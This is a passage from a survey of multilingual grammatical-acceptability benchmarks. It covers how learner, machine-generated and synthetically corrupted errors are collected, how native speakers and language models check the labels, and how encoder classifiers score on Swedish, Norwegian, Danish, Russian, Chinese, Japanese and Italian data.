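The method also repeats acceptable sentences. If a learner made three errors in a sentence, the dataset contains three different unacceptable versions and three identical copies of the corrected one. The classifier therefore has fewer distinct acceptable sentences to learn from than the total number of acceptable entries. Some supposedly acceptable sentences are entries from reference lists, or email headings that have run into the next sentence. Placeholders for names, such as "D-stad" ("D-city"), also tended to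 make the models predict an error.

In the first experiments, the best classifier had an accuracy of 58.3%, where guessing would give about 50%. Volodina and colleagues compared fixed word representations, which are the same wherever a word occurs, with representations from a Swedish version of BERT, which depend on the rest of the sentence. The classifiers with fixed representations reached about 54%. With BERT, accuracy was 56.6% after training on DaLAJ's own categories and 58.3% after training on a wider range of errors from SweLL.

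The best classifier was right on 62.5% of the word-formation items but only 57.2% of the wrong-word items, although it was trained on almost five times as many wrong-word sentences. This fits the problem with "busiga", because a badly formed word is often visible in the sentence itself, while a wrong word may be wrong only given what the writer meant. But the classifiers were also weak by later standards, so the low scores don't show how much of the task is impossible without context.

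### Larger learner corpora in Swedish and Norwegian

*Exploring Linguistic Acceptability in Swedish Learners' Language* (Klezl, Mohammed and Volodina, 2022) continued the experiments and described the task as bordering on both acceptability judgement and error detection. The official successor to DaLAJ 1.0, *DaLAJ-GED* (Volodina, Mohammad and colleagues, 2023), has error detection in its name. It extended the dataset to 44,654 sentences, about half of them acceptable, and covers errors in punctuation, spelling, vocabulary, word forms and syntax. One unacceptable sentence is "Är de verkligen viktigaste i livet?" ("Are they really most important in life?"), which lacks the obligatory article "det".

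They excluded sentences that the annotators had split or merged, and those with unintelligible words or corrections of no identifiable type. They also proofread the development and test sets by hand. They call the unacceptable sentences "hybrid", because a learner made each error but the sentence around it is the annotator's.

Putting back one error at a time can create a mistake the learner never made. One learner began a sentence with "I slutligen" ("In finally"), which the annotator corrected to "Slutligen". Removing "I" meant capitalising the next word, which SweLL records as a separate correction. Undoing only that correction leaves the sentence starting with a small letter. Volodina and colleagues removed some sentences of this kind and relabelled others. They relabelled this one as a capitalisation error.

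To avoid repeating corrected sentences, they used sentences that learners had written without any error and added others from Swedish coursebooks, matched for level. But all the unacceptable sentences come from essays, while many of the acceptable ones come from coursebooks, so a classifier could raise its score by telling the two kinds of text apart.

The best model on the new dataset, a BERT model pretrained on Swedish, had an accuracy of 87.7%. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, reached 75.8%. The large increase from 58.3% doesn't mean that models had mastered the task, since the error types, the acceptable sentences and the training method had all changed.

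*NoCoLA* (Jentoft and Samuel, 2023) uses essays from two Norwegian language exams taken around 2000. The essays are in Bokmål, the more widely used of Norwegian's two written standards, and native speakers had corrected all of the roughly 46,000 sentences. Jentoft and Samuel created one unacceptable sentence for each error, as in the Swedish dataset. In "Jeg er ikke nordmann, med jeg trives i Norge", for instance, the learner wrote "med" ("with") instead of "men" ("but"). The correct sentence means "I'm not Norwegian, but I enjoy living in Norway".

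The dataset has 144,867 sentences, of which 31.5% are acceptable, because many corrected sentences have several unacceptable versions. A second dataset contains 99,115 pairs for tests that compare probabilities. Jentoft and Samuel shuffled the sentences and removed all metadata, including the exam level, to protect the writers. They replaced placeholders with ordinary names, such as "Oslo" for a place. This occasionally introduces an error, because the placeholders don't show whether the original name had a genitive or plural ending.

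They then randomly split the sentences into training, development and test sets. As in the Italian corpus, close variants of a sentence can therefore end up in both the training and test sets.

An English BERT model fine-tuned on NoCoLA was 69.6% accurate, barely more than the 68.5% it would get by rejecting every sentence. Its MCC was 0.24, so it had learned something about the labels, but far less than the best Norwegian model, which scored 0.61.

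Errors by more experienced writers raise a related difficulty. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Icelandic tests used on public leaderboards. One test in the EuroEval collection takes sentences from a corpus of proofread texts and treats every sentence with a correction as ungrammatical. But the proofreaders also corrected style, and the reviewers found 39 stylistic corrections in a sample of 250 sentences. A model that accepts such a sentence may be right about its grammar and still lose a point. Keeping only the corrections of grammar and spelling would remove most of these cases.

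### Using sentences that machines got wrong

The out-of-domain part of RuCoLA, the Russian corpus, consists of 3,608 sentences from nine models. Four translation models produced 1,286 of them, and five models that paraphrase Russian sentences produced the other 2,322. Mikhailov and colleagues wanted a classifier trained on linguists' examples to be useful for checking generated text, so they kept these sentences out of the training set and divided them equally between the development and test sets.

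Machine output doesn't come with judgements, as corrected essays do, so people had to supply them. Native speakers on a crowdsourcing platform first decided whether each sentence contained any violation. To start, they had to label more than 70% of the practice examples correctly. Three to five people judged each sentence, and the majority decided. Mikhailov and colleagues paid about 1,300 workers but used the answers of only 960, excluding workers who had failed at least half of the hidden control questions.

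Next, 30 students of linguistics and philology examined the roughly 1,300 sentences that the crowd had rejected. They assigned each one to morphology, syntax, semantics, hallucination or "other", or changed its label to acceptable. Mikhailov and colleagues removed sentences that fell under "other" or under more than one category. Individual answers matched the combined answer 83% of the time in the crowd's round and 89% in the students' round. Because the students saw only rejected sentences, they could correct the label of a good sentence that the crowd had rejected, but not that of a bad sentence it had accepted.

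The "hallucination" category here covers nonsense, pointless repetition and unfinished translations. This is broader than the usual meaning in writing about AI, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. One example is "Soobshhenie s nej tol'ko po peshke", which Mikhailov and colleagues translate as "Messaging her is only possible by a pawn". In another, "two programs" were carried out "for this program". Hallucinations make up about 38% of the unacceptable machine-generated sentences, nearly as many as syntactic errors (40.8%). Semantic errors account for 11.9%, compared with 40.2% in the part from linguists.

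The boundary between semantic errors and hallucinations is not obvious. One Russian sentence says that Russia has enough forces to carry out preventive strikes, but it uses "zabastovka", the word for a strike by workers, not a military one. Mikhailov and colleagues class this as a semantic error. The sentence is grammatical, as is the Swedish "Alla blir busiga med sociala medier".

Machine output poses fewer privacy problems than students' essays and can cover many topics, and a classifier that recognises its errors can filter out bad text before anyone reads it. But several people must judge every new sentence, and the errors reflect the weaknesses of particular models, all from 2022 or earlier and some of them small. Newer models probably leave half a sentence untranslated less often. A high score on this set would therefore be weak evidence that a classifier can find the subtler faults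 in current machine-written text.

People also found the errors fairly easy to see. When 16 students judged the test sentences, they recognised 84.5% of the hallucinations and 80.1% of the syntactic errors, but only 57.1% of the semantic errors, most of which come from linguists. Better performance on machine output than on linguists' examples may therefore mean only that the machine's errors are more obvious.

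### Deleting and swapping words

A program can generate unacceptable sentences without copying human errors. Nielsen (2023), in *ScandEval*, used this method to build ScaLA, a set of tests in Danish, Swedish, Icelandic, Faroese and both written standards of Norwegian. The original sentences come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences labelled with each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the other words. Nielsen assumed these sentences were correct and made unacceptable versions by deleting one word or swapping two neighbouring words.

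Random damage doesn't always make a sentence unacceptable. Nielsen's example is "Den røde bil er stor" ("The red car is big"). Deleting "røde" leaves "Den bil er stor", which is perfectly good Danish. To avoid such cases, Nielsen tried out deletions and swaps for different parts of speech and allowed only those that had always worked:

- The program does not delete adjectives, adverbs, determiners, numbers or punctuation.
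- It does not delete a noun or name that stands next to another one.
- It swaps two words only if they are different parts of speech.
- It does not swap punctuation marks or symbols.
- If it moves the first word, it also adjusts the capital letters, which would otherwise reveal the swap.

These rules would still allow "Den røde er bil stor" ("The red is car big") and "Den røde bil stor" ("The red car big"). Both are plainly unacceptable, but few writers would produce the first.

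Each language originally had 1,024 training, 256 development and 2,048 test sentences. Nielsen gave the datasets the same size and format in order to compare models across languages. The small training set also makes the result depend more on what a model learned in pretraining. In *Encoder vs Decoder*, Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024) applied the same method to German, Dutch and English treebanks, with the same dataset sizes. The Faroese test set has since shrunk to 1,024 sentences.

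Adding a language takes little work as long as it has a treebank, and the procedure is the same for every language. However, the treebanks differ, and so do the effects of the rules. Nielsen checked by hand that the original sentences were correct, but only for a random sample of the Danish ones.

Ingimundarson and colleagues show what this can miss in ScaLA's Icelandic data. Most of the sentences are transcripts of speeches in parliament, and some contain the transcriber's notes. One sentence that ScaLA labels acceptable has the note "Forseti hringir" ("Speaker rings") in the middle, recording that the Speaker rang a bell because the member's time was up. In another case, the program swapped the two words of the note instead of words from the speech.

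Some damaged sentences are also still correct. One speaker mentioned the proportion of small fishing boats "in this bill", and the program deleted the word for "bill". The result, "in this", works as well in Icelandic as in English. Nielsen's rules permitted the deletion because the noun was not next to another noun. Some of the original sentences contain grammatical errors but are labelled "acceptable". Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how much these faults change models' scores, but a native speaker could have found many of them by reading a sample.

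### Imitating common Danish mistakes

In *DaLA*, Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025) also damaged correct sentences, but chose more realistic errors. They started from a list of common problems in written Danish compiled by the Danish Language Council and the Society for Danish Language and Literature. They scored each problem by how easily a program could reproduce it, what kind of error it was, and how likely the resulting sentence was to be wrong. They turned the best candidates into 14 functions, each introducing one type of error.

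One function swaps the articles "en" and "et", turning "en bil" ("a car") into "et bil". Another confuses "ligge" ("lie") with "lægge" ("lay"). Several swap endings that sound alike but are spelled differently, such as "-ende" and "-ene", or the verb endings "-re" and "-rer". Other errors are real spelling mistakes that lexicographers collected while working on a Danish dictionary.

Some of these errors are possible in very few sentences. For instance, only 1.9% of the 3,828 treebank sentences contain a suitable form of "ligge" or "lægge", while about a third contain articles. The program therefore tries the rarest type of error first and moves to more common types only when the rarer ones do not apply. It uses ScaLA's deletions and swaps only when none of the other types apply, and these account for about 10% of the damaged sentences in the training set.

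Barmina and colleagues checked 13 of the 14 error types, leaving out spelling mistakes because these came from a verified list. They first ran the damaged sentences through a Danish grammar checker. A native speaker with experience in linguistics and lexicography then examined the sentences in which the checker had not found the intended error, using samples for the two largest groups. Averaged across the 13 types, 95.7% of the sentences were unacceptable. The share was lower for errors in the genitive (80%) and for "det" ("it") in place of "han" or "hun" ("he" or "she") (82.4%). Both types are rare, and weighting the 13 types by their frequency in the training set raises the average to about 97%.

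The standard version of DaLA has 1,664 pairs, with the same number of training and test sentences as ScaLA. Both datasets start from the same Danish treebank, so a comparison between them mainly shows the effect of changing the errors. Barmina and colleagues tested ten models on both. They fine-tuned the first four in the table below and prompted the other six with a few labelled examples. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients:

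| Model | ScaLA (Danish) | DaLA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA small, Danish | 0.704 | 0.654 | −0.050 |
| ELECTRA small, Nordic | 0.663 | 0.645 | −0.017 |
| RoBERTa large, AI Sweden | 0.750 | 0.715 | −0.035 |
| DFM sentence encoder, large | 0.703 | 0.742 | +0.039 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.601 | 0.568 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.567 | 0.507 | −0.061 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 0.625 | 0.598 | −0.027 |
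| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.573 | 0.539 | −0.034 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 0.601 | 0.452 | −0.149 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 0.545 | 0.407 | −0.138 |

Nine of the ten models did worse on DaLA, by an average of 0.060. The two Qwen models account for much of this drop, and the other seven fell by an average of only 0.037. For five of the ten models, the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. Barmina and colleagues attribute the tenth model's higher score to its deeper knowledge of Danish, but its intervals overlap so widely that it may not have improved.

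Barmina and colleagues also argue that DaLA separates good models from bad ones more clearly. The range of scores does widen, from 0.21 on ScaLA to 0.34 on DaLA, but again mainly because of the Qwen models. These were the only reasoning models in the test, so their drop could come from the way they reason or from weaker knowledge of Danish spelling and word forms. Models had performed similarly on the two datasets under the default settings, and the differences in the table appeared after the team allowed longer fine-tuning and increased the number of prompted runs from 10 to 50.

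Wrong labels lower scores too, so a harder test is not necessarily better. The manual check makes it unlikely that they explain the larger drops on DaLA, but the better argument for DaLA is that its errors resemble what Danes actually write.

### What each kind of error measures

The wrong article in "et bil" is a typical learner's mistake, and DaLA includes it by design. Linguists have little reason to print such an obvious error unless they are writing about gender. ScaLA cannot produce it because its program deletes and moves words but never changes their form. This limitation matters even more in Icelandic, where nouns and adjectives have different endings for four cases. A model could be poor at choosing those endings and still notice nearly every missing or misplaced word.

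Linguists' examples include constructions that learners seldom attempt, such as questions about part of a distant subordinate clause. They test contrasts that matter to a theory of grammar, however rare these are in ordinary text. Learner corpora give the most weight to the most frequent mistakes, so Jentoft and Samuel say that NoCoLA shows how well a model tells acceptable from unacceptable Norwegian, but not whether it has mastered the full range of the grammar. The mix of errors would also change with the learners' level and mother tongues. RuCoLA's machine-generated part measures how well a classifier detects particular text generators' failures, some of which have little to do with grammar.

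A difference in the source of errors can therefore look like a difference between languages. Swedish, Danish and Norwegian are closely related, but a model might be tested on learners' errors in Swedish and Norwegian and on swapped words in Danish. In the Danish comparison, which kept the language and the treebank the same, replacing most of the deletions and swaps with realistic errors changed one model's score by 0.149. A gap of that size between a Danish and a Swedish test would not be enough to show that the model is better at one language than the other.

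## Checking the labels with native speakers

Corpus builders who copy the star a linguist used to mark a sentence as unacceptable treat one person's judgement as the truth. Researchers have asked other native speakers to judge some of the sentences in English, Russian, Chinese and Japanese corpora, and these speakers disagreed with roughly 13% to 22% of the published labels. Some of the labels are probably wrong, but other disagreements come from borderline sentences, careless answers or differences in dialect.

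### Linguists or ordinary speakers

Linguists have practice in telling a fault in a sentence's structure from an odd topic or a rare word, and colleagues and reviewers often check their examples before publication. The main objection is that an author with a theory to defend may judge sentences the way the theory predicts. Ordinary speakers have no theory to defend, and their judgements are closer to everyday use. But they may misunderstand the task or answer carelessly, and Mikhailov and colleagues note that exposure to ungrammatical language can influence their judgements.

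Large experiments on English have confirmed the overwhelming majority of linguists' judgements from a syntax textbook and from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, according to Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*. But they caution that random samples contain many contrasts nobody disputes, such as "The bear snuffled" and "The bear snuffleds", and high agreement on these is weak evidence about the subtle examples that linguists argue over. They also point out that far more linguists know English well than Hebrew or Japanese. A doubtful Hebrew example can get into a general journal because no reviewer speaks Hebrew, and later researchers who don't know the language can't correct it.

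### Retesting Hebrew and Japanese examples

Linzen and Oseki, native speakers of Hebrew and Japanese respectively, each picked out 14 published contrasts in their own language that they found doubtful. Each contrast pairs a sentence that a linguist accepted with a similar one that the linguist marked as unacceptable. They added four uncontroversial contrasts per language as controls.

Seventy-six Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers, recruited through Facebook, rated every sentence from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). The two sentences of a contrast appeared in separate parts of the experiment. The instructions defined an acceptable sentence as one that would not sound out of place in conversation, whether or not an official language institution would approve of it.

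All eight controls came out as expected, by more than three points each. Among the doubtful contrasts, 7 of 14 in Hebrew and 10 of 14 in Japanese showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. In two of the Hebrew contrasts, speakers significantly preferred the sentence that the linguist had starred. These are four of the results:

| Contrast | Mean rating of the unmarked sentence | Mean rating of the starred sentence |
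|---|---|---|
| Hebrew control: "Dani dropped his keys", with a plural or singular verb for "keys" | 6.44 | 1.45 |
| Hebrew: "The books disappeared from the library", with the subject or the verb first | 6.81 | 6.06 |
| Hebrew: "These are the books that Dan filed without reading", with or without "them" after "reading" | 4.29 | 4.97 |
| Japanese: "Who bought what why?" and "What did John buy why?" | 2.89 | 2.24 |

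Linzen and Oseki deliberately chose doubtful examples, so their results do not give an error rate for the literature. For instance, they took three of the Hebrew contrasts from an article that contains more than a hundred Hebrew examples. They also ran no matching experiment in English, so the study can't show that Hebrew and Japanese judgements are less reliable than English ones. But it does show that a linguist who speaks the language can find many of the weak judgements just by reading. Linzen and Oseki therefore propose an open review system for published judgements, with formal experiments only for the controversial cases.

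Such experiments need many participants. When Linzen and Oseki repeated the analysis with only 20 people per language, the number of significant results in the expected direction fell to 4 in Hebrew and 7 in Japanese. They estimate that contrasts this subtle may require about 100 participants. The panels that check acceptability corpora often have about five members, so a panel that rejects a linguist's judgement of a subtle sentence may well be wrong.

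### Degrees of acceptability

Corpus builders can produce misleading labels when they turn contrasts into labels, as the Hebrew sentence about the library books shows. Speakers preferred the version with the subject first, which supports the linguist's judgement as a comparison. But they rated the starred version 6.06 out of 7 on average, and a CoLA-style corpus would still label it unacceptable. It would label the Japanese question "Who bought what why?" acceptable, despite an average rating of 2.89.

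Warstadt and colleagues defend two-way labels on the grounds that linguists generally design their examples to be clearly acceptable or unacceptable. This is probably true of most examples, including the controls in the Hebrew and Japanese experiments, but it is less true of the subtle examples in journal articles.

To find out whether acceptability itself comes in degrees, Lau and colleagues collected crowdworkers' ratings of sentences, including linguists' examples and sentences that had picked up errors when a program translated them into another language and back. For comparison, people also did two tasks unrelated to language, one about a yes-or-no property and one about a property that varies by degree. The sentence ratings were graded, both on average and within each person's answers, so middling averages don't arise only because some people fully accept a sentence and others fully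 reject it.

Acceptability can be a matter of degree even if some sentences are clearly acceptable and others clearly unacceptable, just as height is a matter of degree even though everybody can tell a very tall person from a very short one. Graded acceptability does not prove that grammaticality is graded too. A grammar could divide sentences strictly into grammatical and ungrammatical, while the effort of processing them produces the ratings in between. Lau and colleagues leave this possibility open, but they think a probabilistic grammar currently explains the ratings better.

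A two-way label discards most of this information. Suppose five people rate sentences from 1 to 4, and an average above 2.5 counts as acceptable:

| Ratings | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | acceptable |
| 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 2.8 | acceptable |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 | acceptable |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 | acceptable |
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2.4 | unacceptable |

The last two sentences differ in only one rating but have opposite labels. A model loses as much for rejecting the sentence with an average of 2.6 as for rejecting one that everybody finds perfect. The ratings 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 might reflect a difference in dialect, which neither the label nor the average would show.

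Ratings are also fairly reliable. *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (2018) compares numbered scales with four other methods, including choices between two sentences, and reports high agreement between participants. Numbered scales were one of the two most stable methods and needed fewer participants than most of the others. Corpus builders who collect ratings could therefore publish the averages with the labels, so that researchers can treat borderline sentences separately.

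### Two labels for Chinese sentences

Hu and colleagues had at least five native speakers rate most of the sentences in CoLAC from 1 (very unnatural) to 4 (very natural). In total, 485 people each rated about 120 sentences. The average ratings determined the crowd labels, which the researchers used as the ground truth in their experiments.

The labels differ, for example, on "Zhangsan de lian shaowei honghong de" ("Zhangsan's face is a bit red"), which combines "shaowei" ("slightly") with "honghong", a doubled form of the word for "red". A linguist presented the sentence as grammatical in a 2013 article, but all six participants who rated it found it unacceptable. Hu and colleagues describe it as colloquial. The six matching ratings are good evidence that many speakers dislike the sentence in writing, though some might still say it.

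The paper doesn't report how often the linguist and crowd labels disagree overall, but its error analysis allows an estimate. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, on the crowd labels and examined its answers on the development set. The two labels differed for 37% of the sentences it misclassified and 15% of those it classified correctly. The model's MCC of 0.56 corresponds to about 80% correct answers at this base rate, so the overall rate of disagreement is about 0.2 × 37% + 0.8 × 15%, or 19%.

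The same figures imply that the model got about 38% of the disputed sentences wrong, compared with 16% of the others. Many disputed sentences are probably borderline, and even a model that knows Chinese well would sometimes score those on the wrong side of the cutoff. Hu and colleagues kept the disputed sentences, arguing that borderline sentences are part of real language.

### Deleting disputed Japanese sentences

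Someya and colleagues used crowdworkers' judgements to remove sentences from only one part of JCoLA. The crowdworkers gave yes-or-no judgements on 200 in-domain sentences from textbooks and handbooks and on all 1,751 out-of-domain sentences from journal articles.

On the in-domain sample, the majority judgment matched the printed label 79.5% of the time. Always answering "acceptable" would match 83.4% of the labels in the full in-domain part, but its MCC would be 0, compared with 0.437 for the majority judgment.

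Someya and colleagues left the in-domain labels as they were. In the out-of-domain part, they deleted the 380 sentences on which the majority disagreed with the linguist. Because of this deletion, the majority agrees with all 1,371 remaining labels. Before it, the majority agreed with 78.3% of the labels, slightly less than for the textbooks and handbooks.

The deletion also raises individual speakers' measured agreement with the labels. They agreed with 85.4% of the remaining labels for the journal examples, compared with 75.9% in-domain. At most half of the speakers agreed with the printed label on any deleted sentence, so their agreement over all 1,751 sentences was no higher than about 78%. The deletion therefore accounts for most of the apparent difference between the two parts.

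This changes what one of the main results means. Someya and colleagues report that several models outscored individual people on the in-domain test, but none did on the out-of-domain test. The models had trained on labels from the same textbooks and handbooks as the in-domain test, so they could learn those books' standards, including judgements that most speakers don't share. The crowdworkers had no such training. The out-of-domain test included only labels that a majority of speakers had confirmed. If the 200 checked sentences are typical, a majority of speakers would reject nearly 1,800 of the 8,649 in-domain labels.

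Deleting disputed sentences leaves only labels that both a linguist and a group of speakers support, but it probably also removes many of the subtle examples that made the journal articles worth including.

### What the human scores measure

Most corpora come with a human score, which researchers use to judge how good a model's score is. The methods behind these scores differ a great deal:

| Corpus | Judges | Labels used for comparison | MCC |
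|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 5 linguistics doctoral students, average of individual scores | linguists' labels | 0.697 |
| CoLA | the same students, average of individual scores | the students' own majority | 0.852 |
| CoLAC | 485 native speakers, average of individual scores | crowd labels that the speakers helped to make | 0.651 |
| RuCoLA | 16 students of linguistics and philology, combined answers | source labels; for machine output, other speakers' labels | 0.63 |
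| JCoLA, in-domain | crowdworkers, individual score | printed labels | 0.384 |
| JCoLA, in-domain | crowdworkers, majority | printed labels | 0.437 |
| JCoLA, out-of-domain | crowdworkers, individual score | printed labels that survived the deletion | 0.653 |
| JCoLA, out-of-domain | crowdworkers, majority | printed labels that survived the deletion | 1.000 |

Hu and colleagues compare their score, which they print as 65.11, with the 69.7 for English, and conclude that judging acceptability is hard and varies from person to person. But each Chinese rater is scored against labels that include his or her own ratings, which raises the result. If five people labeled sentences by tossing coins, each would match the majority label 69% of the time and have an MCC of about 0.38, because each person's own coin decides the majority whenever the other four split evenly.

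The Chinese judges' score should be compared with the English students' score against their own majority, 0.852. On this measure, the gap between the English and Chinese judges is about 0.20, not 0.05. The gap doesn't show that Chinese sentences are harder to judge, because the English judges were doctoral students in linguistics, while the Chinese judges were ordinary speakers from different dialect backgrounds.

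The English students agreed with each other (0.852) much better than with the printed labels (0.697), and their majority contradicted 13% of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that 1% to 2% of the sentences contain mistakes from scanning the books, which can change a sentence or lose its star. They attribute the remaining disagreements to missing context and to differences between the dialects of the students and the original linguists.

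For Russian, Mikhailov and colleagues combined the students' answers using a statistical method that estimates each person's reliability and weights their answers accordingly. Combined answers usually score higher than individual ones, as the Japanese figures show, so an average of individual scores would probably be lower than the Russian 0.63. The 0.63 also covers two kinds of label. The students scored 0.57 on sentences from linguists and school exams, and 0.67 on machine-generated sentences, whose errors are easier to see. The labels for the machine-generated sentences also came from other native speakers, which probably made agreement more likely.

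Models can exceed these human scores, because fine-tuning can teach them the habits of the people who made the labels. Dividing a model's score by the human score in each language also doesn't make the results comparable across languages.

### Using language models to check labels

Hiring native speakers costs money, and they can be hard to recruit for smaller languages, so a benchmark builder might ask language models to check the labels instead. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using 348 English pairs and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. The English pairs had judgements from about 20 people each, and the French pairs had judgements from 12. In 5.5% of the English pairs and 6.6% of the French ones, no more than half of the judges chose the sentence the benchmark counts as acceptable. A good validator should find these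 disputed pairs.

The validators were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. Each model chose the better sentence of every pair and, in separate requests, rated single sentences from 1 to 5. Tang and Qu also combined the three models' choices into a majority vote. They compared these validators with randomly drawn panels of one, three or five human judges, and used the remaining judges' answers as the standard. These are the results for English:

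| Validator | Agreement with the remaining judges' majority | Disputed pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One human judge | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five human judges | 93.4% | 44% |
| Models choosing between sentences | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| Models rating single sentences | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% |

When the models chose between sentences, they agreed with the human majority slightly more often than a panel of five people did, yet they missed most of the disputed pairs. This was possible because disputed pairs were rare. A validator that approved every pair would find none of them and still agree with the majority about 94% of the time. When the models rated sentences instead, they caught more of the disputed pairs but also flagged many good ones. On a score that counts both kinds of mistake, no model matched a panel of three people in either language, though the English result is uncertain because only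 19 English pairs were disputed.

The more serious problem is that the models can disproportionately flag valid pairs that the model under test gets wrong. Suppose that model gets 80 of 100 valid pairs right, and a validator with similar preferences removes ten pairs, including six that the model gets wrong. Its score rises from 80% to 84% (76 of 90), although its grammar is no better.

Tang and Qu found this pattern when they tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For their main analysis, they used Gemini's ratings as the filter. Among the pairs that most human judges supported, the models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those Gemini flagged than on those it approved. Removing all flagged pairs raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of them disputed, and left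 27 disputed pairs in the benchmark. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed.

One French pair contrasts "Les copinages ont occupé la moitié de l'émission!", roughly "Plugs for friends took up half the programme!", with a version that uses the English borrowing "plugs". Eleven of the 12 judges chose "copinages", the intended answer. But six of the seven validators flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred "copinages". Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models learn similar preferences from similar text, but their data show only that the two make similar errors and don't establish the cause.

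Pairs that people flag are also hard for models. Accuracy was 13.7 points lower on pairs flagged by a single human judge and 21.7 points lower on those flagged by a panel of three, which is about the same drop as on pairs flagged by Gemini's ratings. The stronger evidence for a bias specific to models comes from the validators that chose between sentences. They flagged about as many pairs as the panel did, but the tested models' accuracy was 27 to 32 points lower on those pairs.

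The effect on final scores is clearest in French, where all ten models scored higher on the benchmark filtered by Gemini than on one filtered by people, by an average of 3.4 points. Different instructions may partly explain this gap. The French judges had to choose the sentence they found well written, which may have encouraged them to reject anglicisms, whereas Gemini rated how acceptable each sentence was. In English, the average score was the same with both filters.

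Tang and Qu then fixed the whole procedure in advance and repeated the analysis on 756 Dutch pairs with human ratings. The pairs that Gemini wrongly flagged were again harder for the tested models, by 13.4 points, but filtering by Gemini again gave almost the same average score as filtering by people. They recommend that benchmark builders send the pairs a model flags to several human judges instead of deleting them.

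## Training a classifier in one language

A researcher can measure how well a model judges Italian sentences by fine-tuning it on the Italian training sentences and scoring it on the Italian test sentences. Most published results of this kind date from 2021 to 2024 and come from encoders such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which read a whole sentence at once and are small by current standards. Newer benchmarks test large language models instead. *M-GATE* (2026), for example, uses items that professional linguists wrote in 30 languages, including Fijian and Dzongkha, about phenomena that English lacks. The older experiments are still useful because they show how much the training procedure can affect a comparison between languages.

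### From labelled sentences to a score

The program gives the encoder the training sentences in small batches, often of 32, and after each batch adjusts the encoder's weights to bring its answers closer to the labels. The learning rate determines the size of these adjustments. An epoch is one pass through all the training sentences, and most of the teams discussed here used between 3 and 12. The classifier may fail to learn the task with too few epochs or memorise the training sentences with too many. Researchers therefore usually measure the MCC on the development set during training and keep the version with the highest score. They use the test set only at the end.

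The result also depends on chance, because the new output layer starts with random weights and the training sentences come in random order. Researchers repeat the training with different random seeds, which are numbers that determine these choices, and average the scores. Scores can vary a lot between runs. Someya and colleagues trained the large version of XLM-R, the multilingual counterpart of RoBERTa, on Japanese and got an average MCC of 0.214 on the in-domain test, with a standard deviation of 0.128.

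Some runs fail altogether. If more than 80% of the training sentences are acceptable, the classifier can accept nearly every sentence, with an MCC close to 0. Someya and colleagues trained each model 20 times and excluded runs with an MCC below 0 on the development set, so their averages leave out the worst failures. For Chinese, Hu and colleagues reported the median of five runs, which a single failure hardly affects.

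### Italian: a high score that did not carry over

Trotta and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model pretrained on 81 gigabytes of Italian text. It averaged an MCC of 0.603 over ten runs on the in-domain test, compared with 0.278 for an older type of network. English BERT had scored 0.582 on CoLA, so they concluded that such methods can work about as well for Italian as for English, given the same amount of training data.

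The same classifier scored only 0.198 on the out-of-domain test, which uses sentences from psycholinguistic studies, rated by ordinary speakers. Trotta and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a larger share of unacceptable sentences than in ItaCoLA, where it is about 16%. They put the test's share at 24%, but their breakdown by study gives 34%.

The share of unacceptable sentences can't explain the drop by itself. An accuracy of 90.4% and an MCC of 0.603 imply that the classifier caught about 60% of the unacceptable in-domain sentences and accepted about 96% of the acceptable ones. If it had kept these rates on a test with 34% unacceptable sentences, its MCC would have risen slightly, to about 0.63. Its scores on the new test imply it caught only about 20% of the unacceptable sentences, assuming the test portion has the same mix as the whole set.

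The sentences themselves are a more likely cause. They average 10 tokens, compared with 6 in ItaCoLA, and include many examples of a few constructions. Of the 1,683 sentences, 672 were built from templates and another 320 test subject-verb agreement, and nearly half of each group are unacceptable. Many of the training sentences are short examples from books about verb classes, idioms and expressions of place. The classifier also had to match ordinary speakers' ratings instead of linguists' judgements.

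The in-domain score may also overstate the model's ability, since close variants of a sentence can appear in both the training and test sets. In a second experiment, Trotta and colleagues kept all 2,088 sentences annotated for grammatical phenomena out of training and tested Italian BERT on them. The average MCC was 0.363 on sentences with a single annotated phenomenon and 0.308 on those with several. These averages over small categories aren't directly comparable with the overall 0.603, and the annotated sentences may be harder, but the lower scores suggest that the high score depended partly on the split.

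The classifier did relatively well on subject-verb agreement and on cleft sentences such as "È il toro che Aurora ha preso per le corna" ("It is the bull that Aurora has taken by the horns"). It did poorly on sentences that link a subject to a noun or adjective with a verb like "be", and on questions that ask about part of a subordinate clause. English BERT had scored above 0.50 on both. Simple sentences were the easiest category in English but not in Italian. However, only 23% of the Italian "simple" sentences had no other annotation, and the MCC was higher on those, at 0.455. A comparison of "simple" sentences in the two languages would therefore partly reflect differences in annotation.

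### Russian: badly formed words and subtle meanings

Mikhailov and colleagues got their best Russian results from ruRoBERTa, a large model pretrained on Russian. It scored 0.54 on the whole test set, while the students who judged the sentences scored 0.63. The model scored 0.53 on both linguists' sentences and machine-generated ones, but the students found the machine's errors easier, so it trailed them by 0.04 on the linguists' sentences and by 0.14 on the machine-generated ones.

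The recall figures show where it fell short:

| Type of sentence | Recall, ruRoBERTa | Recall, students |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Syntactic error | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| Hallucination | 63.4% | 84.5% |
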